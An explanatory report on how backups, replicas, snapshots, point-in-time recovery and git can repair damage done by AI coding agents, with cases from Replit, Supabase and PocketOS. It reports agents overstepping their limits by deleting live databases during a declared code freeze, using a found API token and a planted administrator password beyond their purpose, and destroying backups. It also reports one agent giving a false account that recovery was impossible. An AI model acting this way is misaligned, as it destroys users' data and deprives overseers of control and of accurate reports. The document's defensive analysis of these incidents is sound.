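# Backups, version control and rollback as recovery from AI agent damage to software systems

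## What can backups, version control and rollback restore?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands, edits files and calls services to complete a software task. Since 2025, such agents have deleted live databases, overwritten project history and destroyed cloud resources, often while doing ordinary work they had been asked to do. Software teams have long prepared for the same losses caused by people and failing disks. They keep backups, record the history of their code in a version control system such as git, and arrange for rollback, the return of a system to an earlier recorded state. How much of an agent's damage these methods can repair depends on what they recorded, how recently, and where the copy is stored.

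An invented case shows the differences. A developer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The test expects an empty customer table, so at 14:05 the agent runs TRUNCATE, a database command that removes every row of a table but keeps the table. The agent runs it on production, the live system that customers use, with a password from the project's settings file. The test passes, but at 15:30 a colleague notices that long-standing customers cannot log in.

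### How a coding agent reaches production data

A language model only produces text, but the software around it passes that text to a shell, a program that executes typed commands, usually with the developer's own permissions. Those commands can then use any credentials within reach. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, says common failures include secrets that the agent and its subprocesses can read, and credentials that authorise far more than the task requires. Agents also call outside services directly, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The same paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% require credentials and 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens.

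Teams have a reason to give agents access to production. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, followed the agent Claude Code through eight database incidents in a live messaging system and found that missing access to production was the most pervasive obstacle. Mostly, the agent couldn't read information such as current locks and full error reports. But the credentials available to an agent may also let it change or delete data. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off the prompt that asks for approval before each command, because the interruptions slowed them down. Their working environments also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, which deletes a whole table, on production systems. The developers had just made both tables as scratch tables and meant to rebuild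 them, so the team lost nothing.

Giving the agent an account with fewer permissions helps, up to a point. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, planted an administrator's password in an application table and ran agents under restricted accounts. Agents saw the password in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24 of those 106, mostly to make a change that the task required but their own account did not allow. The agents ran on small open-weight models, so the rate is weak evidence about commercial products. Still, the shop's accident is of a common type. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, and where nobody had planted malicious instructions for the agent, the most common causes are a wrong target and unchecked authority.

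### What each method could do for the shop

Suppose the shop keeps a replica, a continuously updated copy of the database on a second server. A replica protects against a broken machine but not against TRUNCATE, because the second server repeats the changes made on the first. Percona, a database company, warns that a mistaken deletion reaches replicas nearly instantly, and MySQL's *Delayed Replication* gives the default delay as 0 seconds.

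Administrators can set a longer delay. With a two-hour delay, the shop would have until 16:05 to stop the copying, let the replica catch up to the moment just before the command, and promote it to be the main database. *Configuring delayed replication with MySQL*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives these steps for recovering from an accidental table deletion. With a one-hour delay, the deletion would have reached the replica at 15:05, before anyone noticed. Replicas within a single cluster of Amazon's Aurora database cannot be delayed this way because they read the same shared storage, as AWS's *Configure delayed replication with Amazon Aurora MySQL* explains.

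A snapshot is a record of a disk or database at one moment, often kept on the same storage system as the original. If the shop takes one every hour, the 14:00 snapshot lacks only five minutes of changes. Snapshots take little space because they store only what differs from the original data. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026) note in *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that snapshots are therefore often unusable if the original is unavailable. TRUNCATE leaves the disk in place, so the shop avoids this problem, but a command that deleted the disk could make the snapshots unusable too.

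Some databases take snapshots automatically. Apache Cassandra does so by default before it truncates or drops a table. When Kaya and colleagues tried to recover from their agents' mistakes seconds after each one, they undid 82 of 83 losses with these snapshots. The exception was an UPDATE, which changes rows in place and triggers no snapshot. DELETE doesn't trigger one either, so on Cassandra, whether the shop could restore its data from an automatic snapshot would depend on whether the agent emptied the table with TRUNCATE or DELETE.

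A backup is a separate copy of data that a team keeps so it can restore what it loses. The shop makes one every night at 02:00. Restoring it brings back every customer as of that hour, but not the twelve hours of new accounts and changed addresses that followed. Much of a backup's value depends on keeping it separate from the original. Kaya and colleagues found that agents with unrestricted accounts caused permanent loss in 392 trials. In 215 of these, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, which was in the same database as the original. In most of those 215 trials, the task had told the agent to delete everything not on a list, and the list omitted the copy. In the rest, the agent was freeing disk space. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend that servers and clients be unable to change their own backup settings, a rule that would also apply to an agent running on one of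 those machines.

Point-in-time recovery, which restores an old copy and replays the log of later changes up to a chosen moment, closes most of the twelve-hour gap. PostgreSQL, the open-source database the shop uses, writes every change to a write-ahead log, mainly so that it can repair itself after a crash. If the shop has also been saving that log elsewhere, along with a full copy of the database files (the base backup), its staff can follow the procedure in PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*. They stop the server, set the damaged files aside, restore the base backup and choose 14:04 as the stopping point. When they start the server, it replays the log up to that time. They inspect the result before letting customers back in, and start again if they misjudged when the accident happened.

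This recovery requires an unbroken archive of the log from the start of the base backup, and PostgreSQL does not archive the log until someone turns archiving on. The server archives the log in segments, normally of 16 megabytes, and only when a segment is complete. On a system with few writes, the latest changes may therefore wait a long time to be archived unless an administrator sets a time limit. The shop can still read the unarchived segments only because its disk is intact.

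The method can also restore only the whole database cluster (every database that the server manages), not a single table. Going back to 14:04 would erase nearly an hour and a half of orders from a table that the agent never touched. To keep those orders, the staff can run the recovery on a spare server and copy only the customer table across, but they would still have to merge in the people who registered after 14:05.

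Kaya and colleagues also tested the effect of this preparation without any model, by running a fixed list of mistakes as scripts against PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. With no preparation, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and database permanently destroyed protected rows. None of the four databases could undo a mistake after the commit, the step that makes a change final. With the minimum backup that each vendor documents, no combination permanently destroyed protected rows. The test conditions favored backups, because the researchers took each one immediately before the mistake and no customer wrote anything in between. The conditions also put unprepared MySQL at a disadvantage, because the researchers had emptied its change log, which is on by default. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the backup did not remove an administrator account that a scripted mistake had created.

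Git can repair a different part of the damage, the changes to files. Developers save sets of file changes in it as commits, and they can return the files to any earlier commit. If the agent also rewrote the test or broke the login code, returning to the last good commit fixes that. Git can't restore the customer rows, because they were stored in the database and never committed. The repository probably contains the script that creates the customer table, but the shop already has an empty table, and the script would only create another.

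Soft deletion means marking data as deleted while keeping it recoverable for a set period. The shop's software may do this when a customer closes an account. A TRUNCATE sent straight to the database bypasses that software and removes every row, including those already marked as deleted. Some databases also delay permanent deletion. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, but it has no documented undo for TRUNCATE. If the agent had instead dropped the table on ClickHouse, the shop could have recovered it only until 14:13.

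A staging environment, a copy of the system for trying changes before they reach production, can prevent data loss but can't restore lost data. If the agent had connected to staging, it would have emptied a table of made-up customers. Staging protects production only to the extent that the two systems are separate. In tests on Valkey, an in-memory data store, Kaya and colleagues kept production and staging on one server as databases 0 and 1. Every connection started in database 0, and the agents were told about this setup. In 23 trials, an agent trying to clear staging wiped production because it never switched databases. In 15 more, the agent used a command that clears every database on the server.

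### When a restoration is exact

With the right copy, then, the shop can get its table back. Whether everything is as it was before 14:05 is a harder question. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a scheme for classifying agents' actions by how reversible they are, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- the party doing the restoring already has the authority and the means to write that state back;
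- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The record is incomplete if the shop has only its nightly backup, or if the backup covers the database but not the customers' uploaded photographs, which are in a file store. Even a complete record may be of little use if the backups are in a cloud account that only the founder can open and she is on a flight, or if the only key that decrypts them was on the server that failed. Waghmare and Sufi require that the restoring party need no one else's help, because they want to decide which actions an agent may take unsupervised. An organisation repairing damage needs only someone who can write the data back, although the shop will have to wait if that person works for the hosting provider.

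Recovery can also require reversing effects on outside parties, which restoring a copy cannot do. Suppose that at 15:00 a scheduled job compares the shop's customer table with its payment provider's records, finds the table empty, cancels every customer's subscription and emails them a farewell. When the table is restored at 16:30, it lists subscribers whose subscriptions the payment provider has cancelled, and the customers have already read the email.

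Restoring the exact old state can also destroy work done after the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi restored a file to its original version after an agent's edit and a later, legitimate edit. This erased the later edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares both versions with their common starting point, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. Where they touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. In a parallel test on SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its exact starting state, but also deleted a row that someone had since added. These were small local tests with no simultaneous writers, so they were easier than repairing a shop's database while customers keep arriving. An exact restore there could delete the record of anyone who registered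 between 14:05 and the repair.

### Data, service and consequences

The shop may restore its data and its service at different times, and either can come first. The data are restored when the customer rows are back and correct, and the service when people can log in and buy things. Restoring the service may take more than recovering the rows. For example, replaying PostgreSQL's log does not bring back changes to the server's configuration files, and Chandramouli and Hibbard count such files and the encryption keys among the things a recovery has to wait for. The shop might reopen quickly on the 02:00 backup and merge in the missing twelve hours of data that evening, or it might stay closed until the data are complete. Organisations set a separate limit for each part of the recovery. The recovery point objective (RPO) is how much recent data they accept losing, and the recovery time objective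 (RTO) is how long the service may be down.

Undoing the consequences mostly happens outside the database. The shop reinstates the cancelled subscriptions, refunds anyone it charged wrongly and writes to the people who received the farewell email. These are compensating actions, new actions that offset ones nobody can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi treat a mistake as compensable only if a known further step leads to an outcome that the responsible person accepts, at a cost that is bounded and knowable in advance. Disclosure doesn't meet this test. If the agent had pasted the customer list into a public bug report while explaining its fix, the shop could delete the report, but anyone who had read the list would still have the information.

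To compensate customers, the shop also has to know whom the mistake affected, and that information dates from after 14:05. If the list of cancelled subscriptions is in the same cluster as the customer table, restoring the whole cluster to 14:04 erases the list. The PostgreSQL manual tells administrators to copy the damaged files to a temporary location before restoring, if they have the space. That copy may be the shop's only record of which customers to write to.

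## How is an incomplete recovery measured?

The recovery point objective (RPO) limits lost data, and the recovery time objective (RTO) limits downtime. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) defines both, along with a third, broader limit. It is still the current edition of the guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

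### Limits set in advance

The broadest limit is the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD), the longest total interruption to a business process, such as taking orders, that the people responsible for a system will accept. The RTO is the longest that one part of the system, such as the database server, can be unavailable before the effect on whatever depends on it becomes unacceptable. The RPO is formally the point before the disruption to which the organisation can recover its data, but teams usually state it as a length of time, such as four hours.

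NIST says the RTO must normally be shorter than the MTD, because staff may have to reprocess data after the system is restored. Suppose the shop can go eight hours without taking orders, and its staff need two hours after the restoration to re-enter missing orders from confirmation emails. The RTO for the database can then be at most six hours. NIST does not count the RPO as part of the MTD, but a larger loss of data usually leaves more to re-enter, so restoring from an older backup can also lengthen the interruption.

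Short limits cost money. NIST compares the cost of an outage, which rises with its length, with the cost of the recovery system, which rises as the RTO gets shorter, and recommends the point where the two curves cross. (Strictly, the total is lowest where one cost rises as fast as the other falls, which need not be the crossing point.)

All three limits are targets, and the actual result can be far worse. The shop may set an RPO of one hour, but if its hourly backup stopped working a month ago and it has no other copy, a deletion today would permanently erase a month of data.

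### From the last good copy to restored service

Google Cloud's *Architecting disaster recovery for cloud infrastructure outages* illustrates the RPO and RTO on a line with a single event in the middle. The writes on the left are lost, and normal service resumes on the right. One event is enough for a power failure, which people tend to notice at once. Mistaken deletions can take longer to find. In Microsoft's *Overview of business continuity with Azure SQL Database*, the company warns that its database service typically can't detect deletion or corruption caused by an application bug or human error. The timeline for an agent's mistake therefore needs four times: the last good copy, the damage, its discovery and the return of service. Three lengths follow from them:

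- data lost from before the damage = time of damage − time of the last good copy;
- later work overwritten = time when staff stop new changes − time of damage;
- outage = time when service returns − time when service stopped working.

New changes continue at least until staff discover the damage, unless the damage stops the service. If the shop restores its whole database from the 02:00 backup, it loses the 12 hours and 5 minutes of data recorded before the damage. If staff close the site at 15:30, the restore also overwrites 85 minutes of later work. When the site reopens at 16:30, existing customers have been unable to log in for 2 hours and 25 minutes, but people without an account have been shut out for only an hour.

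The "last good copy" must be one that survived the failure. Hewlett Packard's patent *Method of estimating storage system reliability* calculates data loss the same way, but separately for each kind of failure, using the most recent copy that would still be available afterward. For instance, the shop's 14:00 snapshot may not count if the agent deletes the disk.

Point-in-time recovery to 14:04 reduces the first loss to about a minute. Restoring to a separate database lets the staff keep the later work, and Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's hosted service, restores to a separate database under a new name. Merging the two databases takes time, though, and may lengthen the outage.

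### How much data, and how long to copy it

Restoring from a daily backup loses at most 24 hours of changes made before the damage, and 12 hours on average if the damage is equally likely at any moment. With backups every T hours, the maximum loss is T hours and the average, under the same assumption, is T/2. But agent damage may be more likely at some times of day than others. If the shop's developers run their agents only between 09:00 and 17:00, a backup at 02:00 gives an average loss of 11 hours. Moving the backup to 08:00 would reduce the average to 5 hours without using more storage.

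The length of the outage depends partly on the amount of data. Copying 10 terabytes back at 200 megabytes per second takes 50,000 seconds, or just under 14 hours. If the shop had that much data and began copying at 15:30, it would finish at about 05:23 the next morning and would still have to check the data. Copying takes much longer over a slow connection. Voss recounts that GitLab, a code-hosting company, spent eighteen hours in 2017 copying a snapshot at about 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second, and permanently lost six hours of user data.

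Replaying a log adds to the time spent copying the backup. AWS's *How do I avoid the long point-in-time recovery period* lists the number and size of the logs since the last snapshot among the factors that determine recovery time. More frequent backups therefore shorten a point-in-time recovery even where the log already keeps data loss small. Database size matters much less for some systems. Microsoft's Hyperscale databases use storage snapshots, which the company says allow fast restoration regardless of database size.

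### When discovery comes too late

So far the shop has noticed the damage the same afternoon. Suppose instead that it keeps each nightly backup for 30 days, and an agent deletes the records of customers who have not ordered for a year. Nobody notices until one of those customers tries to log in 40 days later. The last backup containing the records expired about ten days earlier. The shop has lost them entirely, although its backups ran every night and met a 24-hour RPO.

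With daily backups kept for R days, the shop has between R − 1 and R days after a deletion to discover it and save the last good copy, which is 29 to 30 days here. Many services allow less by default. Azure SQL Database supports point-in-time recovery over the past 7 days, which customers can extend to 35. AWS's *Continuous backups and point-in-time recovery (PITR)* also gives a limit of 35 days for continuous backups. Google Cloud's *Disaster recovery scenarios for data* gives 7 days for recovering a corrupted table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, by querying the table's past state.

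Older backups can restore some of the missing data. Microsoft lets customers keep weekly, monthly or yearly full backups for up to ten years. If the shop had kept one from each month, it could restore the missing customers but would lose up to a month of changes to their records, because the log needed to recover those changes would be gone.

Corruption that continues over time is harder to repair than a single deletion. Suppose an agent introduces a bug that blanks a customer's postcode whenever the customer changes a phone number, and each nightly backup copies the blanks. If 100 different customers change their numbers each day, 4,000 postcodes are missing after 40 days. No single backup has both the correct postcodes and the recent orders, so the staff must look for the last good value of each record separately. If backups are kept for 30 days, they can find about 3,000. The 1,000 postcodes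 blanked in the first ten days are in no remaining backup.

Slides from a USENIX conference on running large systems call this kind of problem a "slow bleed" and warn that it may go unnoticed for weeks or months, because each day's damage is hard to detect. Baker, Shah and colleagues modelled storage failures in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* and concluded that finding hidden faults quickly is among the most important protections. A daily count of blank postcodes would probably help the shop more than keeping backups for another year, because staff would see the count rise within days.

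### Typical values, and which apply to deletions

Cloud providers publish typical RPOs and RTOs for different recovery methods. The RPOs and RTOs below come from AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives*, and the relative costs come from AWS's *Defining your DR strategy*. Each method keeps something ready in a second region, a geographic area with its own data centres.

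| Method | What is ready in the second region | Typical RPO | Typical RTO | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and restore | Copies of backups | Hours, or as little as 5 minutes with point-in-time recovery | 24 hours or less | Low |
| Pilot light | A live copy of the data, with application servers off or not yet created | Minutes | Tens of minutes | Medium |
| Warm standby | A small working copy of the whole system | Seconds | Minutes | High |
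| Active-active | A full copy that already serves users | Near zero | Potentially zero | Highest |

These figures are rough. AWS's own *Defining your DR strategy* gives longer RPOs of tens of minutes for pilot light and minutes for warm standby.

They also describe the loss of a region, which is a different problem from an agent's deletion. Pilot light, warm standby and active-active get their short RPOs from replicas, which also copy mistaken deletions. According to the figures in AWS's *Choosing the right database for your RTO and RPO requirements*, a MySQL or PostgreSQL replica in another region is typically less than a second behind. A company that pays for a warm standby therefore still needs backup and restore if an agent deletes a table. Its recovery may take less than the 24 hours in the table, because that figure includes rebuilding the servers and deploying the code in another region,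 and here the servers are still running.

Acceptable downtime varies widely. Google Cloud expects most applications to have a recovery time objective (RTO) of between an hour and a day. Its guide describes a fictional company that accepts no downtime for the most critical 5% of its applications, but lets the least critical 60% stay down for 12 hours after the loss of a region. Even those applications would miss their limit if they had to copy back 10 terabytes at 200 megabytes per second, which would take almost 14 hours.

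### What the RPO and RTO leave out

Measured this way, reversibility is a matter of degree. After the same TRUNCATE, the shop can lose anything from about a minute of customer data to the whole table, depending on which copies survive and when somebody notices. Whether a recovery is good enough depends on the organisation, since a loss of twelve hours meets an RPO of 24 hours but not an RPO of one hour.

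A restoration can meet both limits and still return wrong data. The shop could restore last night's backup in ten minutes, but that backup could contain thousands of blank postcodes. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* therefore recommends judging a recovery test by data integrity as well as by the RPO and RTO.

Neither measure covers disclosure, because the customer list could leak without the shop losing any data or having any downtime. NIST's contingency strategies address availability, meaning timely and reliable access to information, and NIST treats confidentiality as a separate security objective.

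The work and harm caused by losing an hour of data also depend on which hour is lost and what the data was. The shop may take no orders at 03:00 but thousands during a sale. Staff can rebuild some orders from the payment provider's records, but they may have to rewrite lost product descriptions from memory. This work can continue for weeks after the site reopens and the outage has officially ended.

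The length of an outage also doesn't show how it affects users. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on running reliable services, gives the example of a Gmail fault that displays an empty mailbox. If the fault lasts too long, users may conclude that their mail is gone, even though Google has lost none of it. Similarly, the shop's long-standing customers might open new accounts if they couldn't log in, and the staff would later have to merge these with the restored ones.

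A recovery can also leave systems inconsistent with each other. Google Cloud notes that different types of data within one application often have different RPOs, so they may be restored to different moments. Suppose the shop restores its database to 14:04 and its file store to 02:00. Both restores meet their RPOs, but if a customer uploaded a photograph at 11:00, the database now points to a missing file. The payment provider's records are not rolled back at all, so if the staff restored the database from the 02:00 backup instead, those records would include payments for orders that the shop no longer has.

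### Many changes between two restore points

An agent can do far more damage than a person in the same number of hours because it works faster. If changes happen at a rate r and restore points are an interval T apart, up to r × T changes fall between two restore points. Suppose a person editing records by hand makes 20 changes an hour and an agent running a script makes one a second. Between two daily backups, the person can make 480 changes and the agent 86,400. To limit the agent to 480 changes between restore points, an organization would need one every 8 minutes. Azure SQL Database comes close, backing up its log about every 10 minutes, but AWS's backup service offers snapshots at most once an hour.

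A continuous log helps, though the stopping point is harder to choose when changes come quickly. AWS can restore to within one second, but a script that makes 50 changes a second can put good and bad changes in the same second. Staff would then need to stop the replay at a particular transaction instead of a clock time, which PostgreSQL allows. A busy agent also produces more log to replay, so recovery takes longer.

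The delay before discovery matters even more. In the 85 minutes before the shop's colleague noticed the problem, an agent making one change a second would have made 5,100 changes. Some would be sound, and others would depend on the damaged data. Sorting them to keep the sound ones would take the staff about 14 hours at ten seconds per change, as long as copying back 10 terabytes. They could avoid much of that work by taking a restore point before each risky command, regardless of the backup schedule, and checking the result before the agent continues.

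## What was recovered when agents deleted live databases?

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company whose service builds apps from plain-language requests, emptied a live database. Replit was already saving restore points automatically at the time. The agent told the user that the data could not be recovered, but he reported having it back the next day. In July 2026, a developer reported that the model Claude Opus 5 had reset a live database on Supabase, a hosting service for PostgreSQL, and that backups restored only part of the contents.

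### The deletion on Replit

Jason Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of subscription software companies. He spent about 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent and posted about it as he went, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also doubts that such a new project should be called "production". Most of what is public comes from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's messages.

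Two conditions made the deletion possible. Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use, and SaaStr admits in *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* that Lemkin's side had not realised this. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but he could do so only by telling the agent. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent therefore kept all its access.

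On 18 July, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze. SaaStr says the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, and that the agent ran destructive commands after its queries returned no rows. Fortune reported that the agent gave the same explanation when Lemkin questioned it, saying it had panicked at the empty results and acted without approval. A language model generates such an explanation when asked, and the explanation may not reflect what led to the commands. If the queries came back empty before the commands ran, either the queries were faulty or the rows were already missing. A database log could show which, but neither side appears to have published one.

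Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed Lemkin's account of the deletion, writing on 20 July that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database". NDTV reported that he promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem.

The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

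### How Replit's restore points worked

On 16 May, two months before the deletion, Replit (2025) announced a "time travel" feature for moving through a project's history. Soto (2025), writing for Neon, which hosts Replit's databases, explained in *Replit App History* how the feature worked. Neon uses copy-on-write storage, which writes changed data to a new place and keeps the old version, typically for up to seven days. Neon can therefore open a branch, a separate and writable version of the database as it stood at an earlier time, without copying all the data.

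Each Replit checkpoint pairs a git commit with the state of the database at that moment. When a user previews a checkpoint from three days ago, the system works in three steps:

1. Neon creates a branch of the database at the checkpoint's exact time.
2. Neon starts a temporary server for the branch, so that nothing the user does in the preview affects the live database.
3. Replit loads the matching commit and the agent's memory from that time, then builds and runs the app.

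If the user then decides to roll back, Replit puts the branch in place of the current database.

An agent that deletes rows through ordinary database commands adds one more change to this history and leaves the earlier versions in place. It could destroy those versions only by deleting the storage that holds them. That is closer to what happened at the company PocketOS, where one deletion also deleted its backups. The agent's claim to have destroyed every version was therefore unlikely from the start. It also contradicted Replit's quick-start guide, which listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses, as quoted by The Stack.

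### Did rollback or manual work restore the data?

Accounts differ on how the data was recovered and who recovered it. Lemkin credited the rollback in his posts of 19 July. The next day, Masad mentioned backups and "a one-click restore for your entire project state", but he was describing the feature and did not say who had used it in this case. Fortune reported on 23 July that Lemkin had recovered the data "manually". The opening of Fast Company's interview with Masad, as reproduced in the University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, says "Replit was able to recover Lemkin's data".

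All four accounts could describe the same event. Lemkin, rather than the agent, may have chosen a checkpoint and started the rollback, which would make the recovery manual even though the data came from Replit's system. Retyping some 2,400 records by the next day is much less likely. Rollback is the best-supported explanation, because Lemkin named it at the time and the documented feature could have restored the data.

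It is less certain whether the recovery was complete. Lemkin called it a success, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of the restored records with the originals. Counting rows would have been a weak check, since Lemkin also complained that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The rollback would have returned the code to the checkpoint along with the data, and none of the accounts gives the amount of later work he lost. The length of the outage is also hard to measure, because Lemkin found the database empty when he came back to the project and the public accounts don't give the time of the deletion.

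### What Replit changed in rollback

Restoring the data left the agent with the same access as before. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken a new freeze within seconds. Replit responded mainly by separating development databases from production ones. SaaStr also lists one-click restore and checkpoints that include the database as improvements, but according to Soto, Replit had offered both since May.

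Other changes made the existing feature easier to find. SaaStr says the agent had lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025), a set of release notes, announced that the agent could now consult the documentation and that a new display distinguished the two kinds of database more clearly. Replit's *August 8, 2025* (2025) announced suggestions about when to roll back and a way to see the exact time of each checkpoint, which helps users pick the last one before a deletion.

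Separating the databases also changed what a rollback could restore. In Replit's *Data recovery*, a later help page, the company describes three methods:

| Method | What it restores | How far back |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | Code, the agent's memory and the development database, but never production | To any checkpoint the agent created |
| Point-in-time recovery | The production database, to any second | 7 days by default; users can choose from 6 hours to 7 days, or 28 days on some plans |
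| Scheduled backup, if the user turns it on | The production database, from one snapshot a day | 7 to 28 days, depending on the plan |

A user who wants to return both live data and code to the same moment must now restore the production database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. Separate steps are slower than one click, but they let the user repair customer data without discarding newer code.

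Point-in-time recovery on Replit replaces the live data directly. Afterward, the user can restore to an even earlier moment but not to a later one. Someone unsure when the damage happened should therefore try the latest plausible time first and work backward, because a first guess that is an hour too early loses an hour of good data.

Users still need this recovery even though the agent can no longer modify the production database. According to Replit's *Production databases*, publishing an app applies structural changes from the development database to the production one, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent drops a column during development and the user publishes without noticing, the live data in that column is deleted too.

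Replit's help pages also contradict each other about the development database. According to *Data recovery*, a rollback restores it along with the code. According to *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback restores the database only if the user selects "Database" under additional options. One page may be out of date. A user who missed that option could find the tables still empty after a rollback and wrongly conclude that the data was gone, and an agent that relied on the wrong page could tell the user the same thing.

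### The Supabase reset of July 2026

In the second case, the agent damaged production with a command meant for a disposable database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to 28 July 2026. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, gives more detail. Both draw on a Reddit post by the developer, so the facts below rest on one person's account.

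The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website that reviewed software tools, and connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database. The developer let it run commands and fix problems in the database's structure without supervision. The agent used Prisma, which manages a database's structure through migrations, files that each record one change. For some tasks Prisma needs a "shadow database", a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds by replaying the migrations in order.

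The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied the database, as it is designed to do with shadow databases, then began to rebuild it from an outdated migrations folder. The whole episode took about ten minutes.

The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and its users' accounts, reviews and likes. The tables for blog posts and API keys (the credentials that programs use to call a service) disappeared completely because the old migrations did not include them.

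Antipov writes that the developer recovered using backups and data that survived elsewhere, but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Neither account gives the backup's age, how much came from it, or what stayed lost. The amount restored from backup matters because the site's owner can rewrite a tool description but can't recreate someone else's review, so if the backup lacked the latest reviews, they are probably gone.

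The command, `prisma migrate diff`, would also have passed a simple safety filter that requires approval for commands containing DROP or TRUNCATE. Its name suggests a harmless comparison. Antipov recommends requiring approval for Prisma's migration commands as well, and giving agents read-only access by default.

### How far to trust an agent's damage report

Within minutes of the damage, the Supabase agent wrote that it had to stop and check for harm, and then that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer's later account supports this. Replit's agent also admitted its deletion when questioned, but it was wrong about the recovery.

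The difference may be due to what the agent can see. Its session usually contains the commands it ran and their results, so it has some evidence of what it deleted. Whether the data can be recovered depends on the hosting company's storage and retention settings, and Replit's agent had not been able to read the documentation about them. Lemkin called its answer a lie. The answer was false, but the evidence does not show that the agent had the correct information and withheld it. According to Fortune, Lemkin himself thought the agent might not have known about the recovery options.

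Its estimate of the damage was doubtful too. "I destroyed months of work in seconds," the agent wrote, about a project on which Lemkin had been working for nine days. (He may have spent longer gathering the contacts.)

In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes stopping a command in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, after it failed to connect to Supabase. The user then found the whole database empty. The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, said it had accidentally deleted all the tables while trying to reset an administrator's password. That may be true, but the post includes no log to confirm it. The user had only a few active clients and was recovering their information by hand.

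A false report that recovery is impossible can make a temporary loss permanent. Neon typically kept seven days of history, so if Lemkin had believed the agent for a little over a week, the versions he needed would probably have expired. He might also have started collecting the contacts again, and a later rollback would then have erased the new entries. Checking the claim carried little risk, because a preview runs on its own branch and leaves the live database untouched. Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's statement. The Stack blames him for not reading the documentation. That would be a fair criticism of a professional developer, but Replit advertised its service with the story of an operations manager who had no coding skills.

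The false report also spread after Lemkin corrected it. CPO Magazine wrote that the agent had deleted his work "irrevocably", and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described a deletion "without warning or rollback". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin could not roll back, though it also included Masad's statement that Replit had backups. Anyone counting permanent losses from press coverage could easily include this incident by mistake.

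Rolling back can also remove evidence. Replit's checkpoints include the agent's memory and conversation, so a rollback reverts those too. The restored agent has no memory of the deletion or of any warning the user gave after the checkpoint. Before rolling back, the user should save the conversation and command logs somewhere outside the project.

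## How can one deletion remove the backups as well?

Lemkin's data survived on Replit because ordinary database commands left the old versions in storage. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, deleted the storage that held the company's database. The deletion also removed the recent backups, and PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old copy over the weekend. Railway, which hosted the database, then recovered the missing data.

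### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published the next day. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, he writes, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway. In an unrelated file it found an API token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains. It used the token to delete the volume that held the production database, which took a single request and nine seconds.

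Afterward, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, as the Replit case showed, but the deletion request fits this explanation because it identified the volume only by an ID and did not mention an environment. Crane says that written rules in both Cursor and the project prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked.

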